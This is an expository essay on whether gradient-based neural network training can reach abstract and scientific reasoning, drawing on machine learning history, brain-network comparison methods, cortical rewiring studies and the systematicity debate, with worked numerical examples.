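# Whether gradient-based learning can extend from perception to abstract and scientific reasoning

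## Gradient-based learning and the question of how far it reaches

Gradient-based learning is the training method behind almost all current artificial intelligence. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and gradient-based training changes the weights a little at a time to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. During the 2010s, networks trained this way came to match people at recognising objects in photographs. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the method can also produce abstract and scientific reasoning. Abstract reasoning means finding a rule and applying it to cases that look different on the surface. Scientific reasoning means forming hypotheses, deriving their consequences, then testing and revising them. Part of the disagreement concerns the brain, because the inner activity of trained vision networks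 turned out to resemble activity in the visual cortex, and people use the same brain to do science.

### How training changes a weight

The smallest possible network has a single weight, which multiplies the input to give the output. If the weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the correct output, or target, is 3, the network outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1. A common measure of error is the square of the difference between output and target, here (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. By calculus, it is 2 × (output − target) × input, or 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. Because the gradient is negative, a larger weight would lower the error. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight by the size of the gradient times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8, and the error falls from 4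 to 1.44. Further steps bring the weight towards 1.5, where the error is zero. The steps have to be small, because a learning rate of 0.3 would raise the weight from 0.5 to 2.9 and the error from 4 to 7.84.

Real networks have many weights in succession, and an early weight affects the output only through the later ones. Backpropagation works out each weight's share of the error. Suppose a second weight, equal to 1, multiplies the result of the first. The output is still 1, and the error changes at a rate of 2 × (1 − 3) = −4 as the output changes. The second weight's input is 1, so its gradient is −4 × 1 = −4. The first weight acts through the second, so backpropagation multiplies −4 by the second weight (1) and then by the input (2), which gives −8. One step at the same learning rate moves the weights to 0.9 and 1.2, and the error drops to about 0.71. Neuroscientists and computer scientists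 use the term credit assignment for the problem of working out which connections should change and how.

Gradient-based learning took decades to develop. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the 1950s learned by small changes to one layer of weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert then showed how few distinctions a single layer can draw, and they doubted that anyone would find a way to train several, as Sejnowski (2020) recounts in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*. Backpropagation can train several layers, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, reported that the units between input and output came to represent important features of the task. Earlier methods such as the perceptron's could not create such features. Present-day training averages the gradient over a small batch of examples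 before each step. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, liken the error to a hilly landscape with very many dimensions. Sejnowski notes that training rarely gets stuck in the first valley, because with so many dimensions most flat places are saddles that still have a way down.

### From layers to reasoning models

A typical unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Without this cutoff at zero, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, just as the two weights above amount to a single multiplication. The cutoff lets each layer combine the features of the layer below into more abstract ones, such as edges into shapes and shapes into objects.

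*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, for machine translation. For each word in a passage, the transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query with the keys of the other words to measure how well they match, scales the matches so that they sum to 1, and averages the values in those proportions. If the scaled matches are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the value of the word with the 0.7 match counts most in the average passed to the next layer. Which words the network combines therefore depends on the passage and is not fixed in advance by the wiring.

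Training a large language model (LLM) starts with pretraining on text. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The error is larger when it gave the actual one a lower probability. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself supplies a new target at every word. By comparison, a human label that picks one category out of a thousand carries at most about ten bits of information.

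Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained such a model, GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and found that it could pick up tasks from its prompt. For example, given several English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word, the model would supply the French. The weights do not change during this in-context learning. Brown and colleagues describe pretraining as a slow outer loop, in which gradient descent builds general skills, and in-context learning as a fast inner loop, which applies them. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. This matters to the debate about the reach of gradient descent because a rule found inside a prompt is not itself the product of a gradient step, although gradient descent produced the ability to find it.

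A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Prompted with worked examples that showed only answers, the model answered 27. Prompted with examples that included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Both the content of the steps and their place before the answer mattered. To test whether the steps helped because each extra word gives the network more computation, the researchers had two models write a row of dots instead, and accuracy stayed about the same as with no steps. Steps written after the answer did not help either.

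Prompting relies on what a model learned in pretraining, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable problems changes the model's weights again. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, and a program checks each final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The ease of automatic checking is one reason this training became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the most common version, each answer's score is the difference between its reward and the average reward for all attempts at that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A gradient step then makes the words of the right answers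 more probable and those of the wrong answers less so.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way, using groups of 16 answers. It added an equally weighted reward for correct formatting and gave the model no human-written solutions to imitate at this stage. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought also grew much longer and began to include checks and changes of approach, though the reward covered only the answer and its format. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points to two limits of this crude signal: every step in an answer gets the same score, good or bad, and the model learns nothing from a problem if none of the sampled answers is right. The starting model must therefore already succeed sometimes, which makes it hard to say how much of the final ability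 came from pretraining. Outsiders can seldom check, because most companies keep their data private. *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception, a reasoning model released with its training data and every intermediate stage.

### What seeing, reasoning and doing science demand

Perception requires giving the same answer when irrelevant details change. A typical task is to identify which of a thousand kinds of object a photograph shows, whatever the lighting, position or background. People do this in a fraction of a second but cannot explain how they do it.

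Abstract reasoning requires a rule that still applies when all the surface details change. McClelland, in *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks* (2022), uses a puzzle in which the solver places two crosses in every row, column and outlined region of a grid, with no two crosses touching, even at a corner. Most people soon notice that a region three cells long and one wide must have its crosses at the two ends. A more general inference is that if a region lies entirely within one column, it contains both of that column's crosses, so every other cell in the column is empty. Someone who understands this can state it, teach it and apply it to a new grid.

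Scientists have to work out the rules for themselves, and often have to find the problem too. McClelland's example is Newton's surmise that one force governs both a falling apple and the Moon, which a short calculation can test. If gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple, should fall towards the Earth with 1/3,600 of the apple's acceleration, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The Moon's distance and its 27-day orbit give the same figure. If they had not, Newton would have had to revise or drop the law. McClelland considers the ability to recognise an unsolved problem and pursue it for weeks or years central to such achievements. He judged this to be beyond the systems of 2022, but later results in mathematics have at least partly overtaken that judgement.

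### How researchers compare a network with a brain

One of the two main methods for comparing networks with brains is the encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from a network's activity. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, used recordings of eight people who each looked at 10,000 photographs in a brain scanner. They ran the photographs through a vision network and recorded the activity of its units. For each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, they fitted a weighted sum of the units to match the voxel's response as closely as possible, with a penalty on large weights. They then measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses to images left out of the fitting. It was about 0.45 for the best voxel and averaged 0.09 across voxels, compared with 0.03 for the same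 network before any training. The untrained network is a useful baseline because its score can't be a result of learning.

The fitting is also the method's weak point. *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* (Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield, 2020) points out that a linear map may exist between two systems whose activity patterns differ greatly, for instance in how many units are active at once. The fitted weights are also hard to interpret, according to *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018).

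Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the fitting. It tests whether items that the network represents similarly also evoke similar brain activity. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes three steps: measure the activity pattern for each item, tabulate the distance between every pair of patterns, and correlate the network's table with the brain's.

Suppose that three voxels respond to a white cat with activity (1, 1, 1), to a black dog with (1, 1, 3) and to a white car with (3, 5, 5). Network A has two units, which respond to the same items with (0, 3), (0, 4) and (4, 0). The brain has three numbers per item and the network has two, so their patterns can't be compared directly, but each gives three distances, one for each pair of items. Network B, by contrast, sorts the items mostly by colour.

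| Pair | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Cat and car | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog and car | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Correlation with brain | | 0.92 | −0.71 |

Network A wins easily, even though it places the dog further from the car than the cat is, while the brain has them the other way round. Correlating only the rank order of the distances lowers its score to 0.5. Nearly all of the 0.92 comes from the coarse difference between animals and cars. Saxe and colleagues raise the same worry about real studies, where the difference between animate and inanimate things may drive much of the agreement. Real studies do use far more items, however. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* uses 118 images, which give 6,903 pairs.

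RSA can also miss a match that is there. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four model neurons whose preferred directions are evenly spaced around a circle. Turning all four preferences by the same angle loses no information about the stimulus, yet the similarity between the responses to two directions at right angles varies from 0 to 0.5 depending on that angle. Neither RSA nor regression is better in every case. In simulations where the right model was known, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, found that regression beat a common form of RSA when responses were plain weighted sums of features, and that some forms of RSA beat regression when responses depended on the distances between items through an S-shaped curve. A high score for brain alignment, the general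 name for such correspondences, therefore depends on the method and the set of items as well as on the network and the brain region.

### Two questions and four views

In 2012 a deep network trained on more than a million labelled images almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition, which required programs to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Computer vision researchers soon abandoned their hand-designed methods, and neuroscientists began comparing the new networks with the visual system and reporting resemblances. Many inferred that sophisticated behaviour in people and animals might emerge from a few computational principles, given rich enough data and the right optimisation. Saxe and colleagues state this inference but also warn that the resemblance to the visual system might be overstated.

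In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, three of the method's pioneers, were more guarded about what it had achieved. They used the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between system 1 thinking, which is fast and effortless, and system 2 thinking, which works through a deliberate sequence of steps. They wrote that deep learning was most successful at perception and other system 1 tasks, and that its use for system 2 tasks was "still in its infancy". They expected larger networks to perform much better, but held that scale alone would not overcome some fundamental deficiencies, including the need for far more examples than people require and poor performance when conditions change. To address these, they still proposed neural networks trained by gradients, but with new architectures and training suited to reasoning. The largest model the article discusses is GPT-3,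 and it was written before reinforcement learning on checkable problems transformed language models.

The debate since then has often conflated whether gradient-based training reaches abstract and scientific reasoning with whether a network's resemblance to the brain was ever good evidence that it would. These are separate questions. Training might produce excellent reasoners that work nothing like a brain, and a vision network might share real mechanisms with the visual cortex even if the brain reasons by other means. The resemblance would be evidence about reasoning only if it reflected shared mechanisms and the brain learned to reason in much the way it learns to see. The second condition is unsettled. Sejnowski describes the cortex as a general-purpose learner with similar cell types and wiring throughout, yet he also expects that general intelligence will need ideas from other brain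 regions and major breakthroughs.

There are four views on these questions. The first is that perception and reasoning use the same learning method, so training that reproduces perception should also reproduce reasoning, given enough data and scale. The second is that reasoning depends on structure, such as symbols, variables and rules, which designers must build in because gradient descent will not reliably find it. The third is that brains learn in ways that current training does not, so success at perception is a poor guide to success at reasoning. The fourth is that the method should be judged by what trained systems have achieved in mathematics and science, not by how it compares with the brain.

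## The argument that one learning method serves both seeing and thinking

People who expect gradient descent to reach reasoning often start from the brain. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns to recognise faces and later learns algebra. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Networks trained by gradient descent to recognise objects come to resemble the visual cortex, although nobody designed them to.
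2. The cortex has much the same structure throughout, and it learns most of what it does, including how to reason.
3. Gradient descent can learn whatever the cortex learns, given enough data and a large enough network.
4. Therefore gradient descent can produce reasoning as well as vision.

The resemblance in vision is the main evidence for the third premise. If gradient descent produces vision like the cortex's, it may also produce the cortex's other abilities.

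### A brain that learns nearly everything

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the case at length. Cannell argues against the evolved modularity hypothesis, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made popular. According to that hypothesis, the mind is a collection of largely innate programs, each of which evolved for a particular problem such as recognising faces or finding food. Cannell proposes instead that the genome supplies a learning mechanism, a reward system, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that the rest comes from experience.

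One reason is the size of the genome. In an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer, genes can specify every connection. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome can only describe a general plan and repeat it. The primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, has about 200 million neurons, but Cannell sees no reason to think it needs more genetic instructions than any other area. He admits that this is hard to quantify.

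In Cannell's account, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn to route information between areas of the cortex. A system that can choose between movements can also choose between tasks and subgoals. Reasoning would then be a learned sequence of operations by different cortical areas, rather than perception on a larger scale.

The idea of a uniform cortex is older. *How uniform is the neocortex?* (2020), another LessWrong essay, quotes Jeff Hawkins's account of a 1978 proposal by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. Mountcastle observed that the areas for hearing, touch, movement and language have the same layers, cell types and connections, with differences so slight that trained anatomists disagree about them. He inferred that every area performs the same basic operation, and that an area is visual or motor only because of what it connects to. But tissue that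 looks alike could still compute different things, so a better test is to change an area's input and see what it does.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, removed the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus of newborn ferrets, which relays signals about sound to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes grew into the thalamus instead, and visual signals reached the primary auditory cortex. The researchers later showed the animals striped patterns at various angles and imaged the activity there.

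In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at one angle. Neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar angles, and the preferences change around certain points like the vanes of a pinwheel. The rewired auditory cortex developed the same kind of cells, as sharply tuned as those in normal visual cortex. The auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets did not respond to the stripes. The wiring within the rewired area also changed. A tracer injected at one spot revealed about 12 patches of connected cells in both rewired and visual cortex, compared with 4 in ordinary auditory cortex.

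Rewired auditory cortex had a coarser, less regular map than visual cortex, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre compared with 4.5. Cannell suggests that crude surgery may explain the difference. Auditory cortex might also have built-in limits on what it can become, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

*Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (Mind Hacks, 2006) describes a companion experiment that tested what the animals perceived. The experimenters rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go left for a light on the normal side and right for a sound. They then presented a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went left, whereas an animal that experienced the light as a sound should have gone right. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than through the normal one.

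In *Against cortical reorganisation*, the neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer (2023) describe a further check, in which destroying the relay to the ordinary visual cortex hardly affected the response to light, whereas destroying the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced it. They accept that the rewired area was guiding behaviour, but doubt that it had acquired a new kind of computation, because the animals only had to detect a light and auditory cortex already detects signals. The original experimenters had made a similar suggestion, that primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive.

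This reading partly supports the argument, because it includes the common operation that Mountcastle proposed. But it covers only sensory areas. Makin and Krakauer point out that nobody knows what would have happened if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which lacks features that the primary sensory areas share. An argument about reasoning needs uniformity to extend to the prefrontal cortex.

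### Blindness and the loss of a hemisphere

Evidence from people covers a wider range of abilities. Researchers can briefly disrupt a patch of cortex with magnetic pulses from outside the skull. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that pulses over the visual cortex impair Braille reading, verbal memory and the ability to locate sounds in people blind from early life, but do not affect sighted people's performance on the same tasks. One expert Braille reader, blind since early life, could no longer read Braille after a stroke damaged the visual cortex on both sides. Cannell adds that some blind people can navigate by echoes, and that a brain-imaging study found that they process the echoes mainly in the visual cortex.

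These areas might be learning new functions, or they might already have had the relevant abilities. *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* reports that after sighted adults wore blindfolds for five days, touch activated their visual cortex, and magnetic pulses applied there disrupted their ability to tell Braille characters apart. The pulses had no such effect before the blindfolding or after the blindfolds came off. A change this fast suggests that existing connections had become effective. Areas also tend to keep their usual function when their input comes from a different sense. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes an area that responds to visual motion in sighted people and to moving sounds and touches in blind people.

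Makin and Krakauer conclude that no brain area takes on a new kind of computation at any age. In cats born deaf, silencing the primary auditory cortex by cooling it did not affect vision. Cooling a higher auditory area that normally helps locate sounds made the cats worse at locating things they saw. That area apparently still served to locate things, but by sight instead of hearing.

The verbal memory result would support the argument most, because remembering words is very unlike seeing, but it is also among the least secure. Makin and Krakauer object that magnetic pulses affect tissue beyond the target, and that the findings on language and memory in blind people's visual cortex have many other possible explanations.

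*How uniform is the neocortex?* also cites a man who lost his left hemisphere to surgery at age five. He grew up with above-average intelligence, graduated from college and held steady jobs. The left hemisphere usually dominates in language, so the essay infers that the right must have taken on its functions. Makin and Krakauer agree that the right hemisphere can support language, but note that it already helps process language in most people. In children who had a left-sided stroke around birth, language activity appears in the right-hemisphere areas that mirror the usual ones. The case therefore shows how much an area can do when its counterpart is gone, but it doesn't show that any piece of cortex can learn any task.

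### Why each area does the same job in everyone

One objection from a reader called V_V, in the comments on Cannell's essay, was that the areas of a general-purpose cortex should specialise differently from person to person. When researchers train an artificial network twice from different random weights, its units specialise differently each time. But the same cortical areas do the same jobs in nearly all people, and often in other species.

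Cannell replied that location explains much of the pattern. Signals from the eyes and ears enter the cortex at fixed places, and long connections use more resources, so each area takes on work suited to its position. V_V objected that the eyes are at the front of the head and the visual cortex is at the back. Cannell answered that visual signals first pass through the thalamus, near the centre of the brain, so moving the visual cortex forward would bring no advantage. This explains the sensory areas reasonably well, but it does less to explain why language usually favours the left hemisphere, since the two halves of the brain are nearly symmetrical.

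V_V also asked why brain damage can cause lasting, specific disabilities such as face blindness if other areas could learn the lost skill. Cannell compared the damage to losing software along with the hardware that held it, and said people often relearn what they have lost. Strokes around the time of birth are hard to square with this reply, because a newborn has learned little and has years in which to learn, yet Makin and Krakauer report that most of these children have lifelong disabilities. But such strokes can also destroy the fibres that connect areas, so the poor recovery does not show that the surviving cortex was unable to learn.

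Another reader noted that the rewiring experiments mostly replace one sense with another, and asked whether anyone had seen cortex rewired for a drastically different purpose. Cannell couldn't recall a specific example. He acknowledged that motor, sensory and association areas differ somewhat in their fine circuitry, and that some motor areas have larger output cells. He also thought that different parts of the brain probably use different learning rules, though every part learns. This concession is significant because the brain could then learn to see and to reason by different methods.

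Studies of development suggest that genes and experience both shape the cortex. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* reports that the cortex begins as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Gene-regulating molecules then give its regions separate identities, and neural activity helps to shape the finer structure within each area. Cannell himself wrote that the brain "is certainly not a pure ULM", his abbreviation for universal learning machine. One reader concluded that the brain probably combines general plasticity with strong genetic tendencies. This view fits the evidence better than a purely genetic or purely learned account. The argument for a single learning method can still hold if the genetic contribution is simple enough for designers to supply or for training to replace.

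### What a person can do in a tenth of a second

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, made an argument in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* (2015) that does not depend on a uniform cortex. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so it can fire only about 10 times in the tenth of a second in which people can recognise an object or a face. The brain must therefore recognise it in about 10 successive steps, with many neurons working in parallel at each step. A network's layers also work one after another, so a large enough network with 10 layers should be able to do the same.

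The argument applies to any skill that even one person can exercise that quickly. It also implies a limit on the size of the network needed, since the brain is large but finite. In Beyer's interview *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (2015), Sutskever called the argument old and said he had seen a paper on it from the early 1980s.

The weakest assumption is that one artificial unit can do what one neuron does. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a critical commentary, calls the resulting claim "extraordinarily dubious". Sutskever acknowledged in 2015 that real neurons might be much more or much less powerful than artificial ones. If imitating one neuron took five layers, the network would need 50 layers instead of 10, and the argument would still work. It would fail if imitating a neuron took so many extra layers or units that nobody could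 build the network.

Even if a suitable network exists, training still has to find its weights. A chess master may judge a position at a glance, but the argument doesn't account for the years of practice this takes. Sutskever was careful to write that a network could do the task if its connections had the right values, and he called it a fortunate fact that gradient descent finds such values for many practical problems.

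Sutskever also gave an example where gradient descent had failed, the parity problem, which is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. For 1011 the answer is yes, and changing any single digit reverses it. No single digit is correlated with the answer, so the network has no simple correlation to start from. Sutskever trained networks on strings of 25 and 29 digits but never 31, though he did not claim that longer strings were impossible. His explanation was that networks first learn obvious correlations in the data and then build on them to find subtler ones. Photographs contain many obvious correlations. If some kinds of reasoning have few, success in vision is a poor guide to how well gradient descent will learn them.

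### The extra step for slow thought

Much of abstract and scientific reasoning takes far longer than a tenth of a second. By the same arithmetic, a minute of thought allows 6,000 successive firings, whereas a 10-layer network performs 10 steps. Designers could add thousands of layers, or they could run the same layers repeatedly and feed the results back in, as a language model does when it writes a chain of thought. A 60-layer model that runs once per word performs 6,000 layer steps to write 100 words, and each run can use the words already written.

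Sutskever told Beyer that depth is the sequential part of a network's computation, and that models that can take more sequential steps should be more successful. In a 2024 talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, he equated the processing in that first tenth of a second with intuition. He said that deep learning had mostly reproduced intuition and that reasoning was only beginning to appear.

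Repetition supplies enough steps, but they also have to be the right steps. The speed of neurons suggests that a network could perform each tenth of a second of a person's thought if it started from the same information as the brain. To join these steps together, the network must also learn in training to keep the intermediate results it will need and to choose what to do next. The label on a photograph gives the correct output for a single pass through the network, whereas a reward for the final answer credits every step of a long calculation equally. Cannell argues that the basal ganglia solve this problem in the brain, but his account of how they do it is largely a proposal.

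### From what the cortex learns to what gradient descent learns

The argument depends most on the premise that gradient descent can learn whatever the cortex learns. Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform and learned all its abilities, that would show only that some learning process, starting from a human brain's initial structure, can produce reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* quotes a more general argument that Sutskever made in 2025, that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital one should be able to do the same things. This argument has the same limit, because it gives a reason to think that some program can reason, but not that gradient descent will find it.

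The resemblance between trained networks and visual cortex is weaker support for this premise than it first appears. Cannell reports that many different learning algorithms develop features like those of the cortex when given suitable sensory data. He takes this as evidence that the data determine what a general learner becomes. But if many algorithms reach the same features, the resemblance can't show that the cortex learns by gradient descent or anything close to it. Cannell thought backpropagation biologically implausible and favoured a related method, target propagation. V_V replied that this was still highly speculative.

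A defender can answer that if the data determine the result, any sufficiently powerful learner will end up with similar abilities, whether or not it works like the cortex. This version of the argument is better because it does not depend on how neurons adjust their connections. But the evidence for it comes mainly from sensory features, and the parity problem shows that a learner can fail to find a solution it is able to represent.

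The argument also risks being circular. *How uniform is the neocortex?* considers the possibility that the genome contains a separate ready-made response to each kind of input, much as a stem cell develops according to its surroundings. The rewired ferrets would then have activated an inherited program for vision instead of learning to see. The essay's main reason for doubting this is that one general method had worked for images, speech and the board game Go. Without looking ahead at possible moves, the network in the Go program AlphaGo Zero had a playing-strength rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the earlier program that had beaten the European champion 5–0. These results are good evidence that general learning methods exist. But if they are used to show that the cortex is a general learner, the cortex can't then count as independent evidence that deep learning is general.

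V_V also argued that people learn from far less data than networks, which suggests that the brain starts with stronger inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some solutions over others. Image recognition at the time required a dataset the size of ImageNet, and machine translation needed millions of sentence pairs. Cannell called such comparisons complicated because a network that learned Atari games started with nothing and played some of them better than people after a few days, whereas a person who picks up a game quickly already has years of practice in seeing and moving. Earlier learning explains part of people's advantage, but nobody in the exchange measured how much comes from it and how much from the structure of the brain at birth.

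## The argument that reasoning needs built-in structure

Many cognitive scientists doubt that a general learner will learn to reason just by receiving enough data. They think a reasoner needs symbols that keep their meaning when recombined, and rules that apply to any symbol of the right type. The argument took its modern form in the 1980s, when backpropagation popularized connectionism, the use of neural networks as models of the mind.

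### Thoughts that come in families

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, start from an observation about language. No native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised English from an enormous phrase book could have exactly this gap, because it is possible to learn one entry without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn use the word systematicity for the way such abilities come together. Their argument runs as follows:

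1. Whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement.
3. Parts that keep their meaning when rearranged amount to a language of thought, with its own vocabulary and grammar.
4. Connectionist networks have units and connections, but no parts of this kind.
5. Therefore the mind is not a connectionist network at the level that explains thinking.

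The fourth premise depends on how a network represents a thought. Suppose it represents "John loves the girl" with three units, one for "John as lover", one for "loves" and one for "the girl as loved". To represent "the girl loves John", it needs two more units, "the girl as lover" and "John as loved". The units have nothing in common even where their labels share words, so a network could have the first three without the other two. Training might produce all five, but Fodor and Pylyshyn object that systematicity would then be an accident, whereas they hold that every mind has it.

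They make the same point about inference. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" and from a sentence listing four people can also infer it from one listing three. A network with a separate mechanism for each length could succeed with two and four people but fail with three.

An older argument relied on the claim that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, which connectionists could reject as an idealisation. The argument from systematicity needs only ordinary sentences, and may not need language at all. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that any animal that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square, though they acknowledged that this was an empirical question.

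### A dilemma for networks as theories of mind

Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks as the hardware for a symbol system. *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma this creates for connectionism. If connectionism can't explain systematic thought, it is an inadequate theory of the mind. If it explains systematic thought by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

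If training led a network to implement a symbol system, gradient descent would have produced a reasoner, even though Fodor and Pylyshyn would be right that reasoning requires symbols. That would disappoint connectionists who hoped to do without symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn also held that symbolic theories do not settle how much of the mind is innate. Their argument therefore concerns what a reasoner must contain. Concluding that designers must build in that structure requires the further premise that training will not find it.

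Their argument bears more directly on whether resemblance to the brain is good evidence. A VAX, a common computer of the time, is also a network of elements that switch state when enough excitation reaches them, yet it processes symbols. They allowed that anatomy might reveal something about function in the earliest stages of vision, where the input has a spatial layout, but they saw no reason to expect this for something as abstract as reasoning. If they are right, a network could match the visual cortex closely and still reveal nothing about how people reason.

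### Binding words to roles by multiplication

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990), a direct response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, showed how a network could represent structure without a separate unit for each combination. Each item, or filler, is represented by a list of numbers, and so is each role it can play. The tensor product of a filler and a role multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. The sum of the tensor products for all the filler-role pairs represents the whole structure.

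Let John be (1, 2), the girl (3, 1), the subject role (1, 1), and the object role (1, −1). The example omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| The girl as object | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum for "John loves the girl" | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Sum for "the girl loves John" | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

Adding the two word vectors would give (4, 3) for both sentences, but their tensor products differ. One can find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row by the subject role (1, 1), adding the results and dividing by 2, the role's product with itself. The first row gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, so the subject is (1, 2), which is John. The same procedure gives (3, 1), the girl, for the second sentence.

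Recovery is exact here because the two roles are at right angles. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) explains that recovery can also be exact for other roles, with an adjusted calculation, as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others. Lists of two numbers have room for only two such roles. If the verb "loves" were (2, 2) and shared this space with the role (1, 0), asking for the subject of the first sentence would return (2, 3), which is John plus half of "loves". A network can avoid this interference by using longer lists.

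Any filler can combine with any role, so a network that can represent one sentence can represent the other. But no unit stands for John, since all four numbers in the sum depend on both people. Smolensky hoped this would let him escape the dilemma. He thought a network that merely implemented a symbolic program would be just as brittle as the program, so he wanted his network to process these structures by satisfying many soft constraints at once instead of applying rules one by one.

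Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that John is not really present in such a sum and so cannot cause anything. This objection seems weak, because later connections can recover John's numbers by multiplication, and those numbers can then affect the output. Still, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the proposed models, including Smolensky's, met the challenge.

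Smolensky's construction proves that a network can hold symbolic structure, but a designer chooses the roles. He doubted that the learning methods of 1990 could find such representations for language. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, report in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) that trained LLMs come close to this format although nobody built it in. They favour limitivism, a middle position in which networks approach symbol systems without exactly becoming them.

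### Rules that hold for every value

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks have trouble with variables. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), he uses the equation x = y + 2 as an example. Someone who understands it can set y to 5, or to a number they have never used before, and add 2. Marcus argues that the human mind depends on such rules, while standard layered networks need many samples to approximate them.

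Joar Skalse's essay *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* illustrates the problem using the identity function, whose output is the same as its input. Suppose a network has four input units for the digits of a binary number and four output units, with every input connected to every output. It is trained only on even numbers, such as 0010 (2), 0100 (4) and 1100 (12). A person who saw these examples would expect 0111 (7) to give 0111, but the network will probably give something close to 0110 (6).

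The network makes this mistake because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input, and the last digit of an even binary number is always 0. Every weight leading from the last input therefore has a gradient of 0 and keeps its random starting value. Suppose the weight from the last input to the last output starts at 0.1. The last output should be 0 in every training example, so training moves its other weights towards 0 but leaves this one at 0.1. Given 0111, the network then produces a last output of about 0.1 instead of 1. Adding layers doesn't solve the problem, because the weights leading from the last input still have a gradient of 0.

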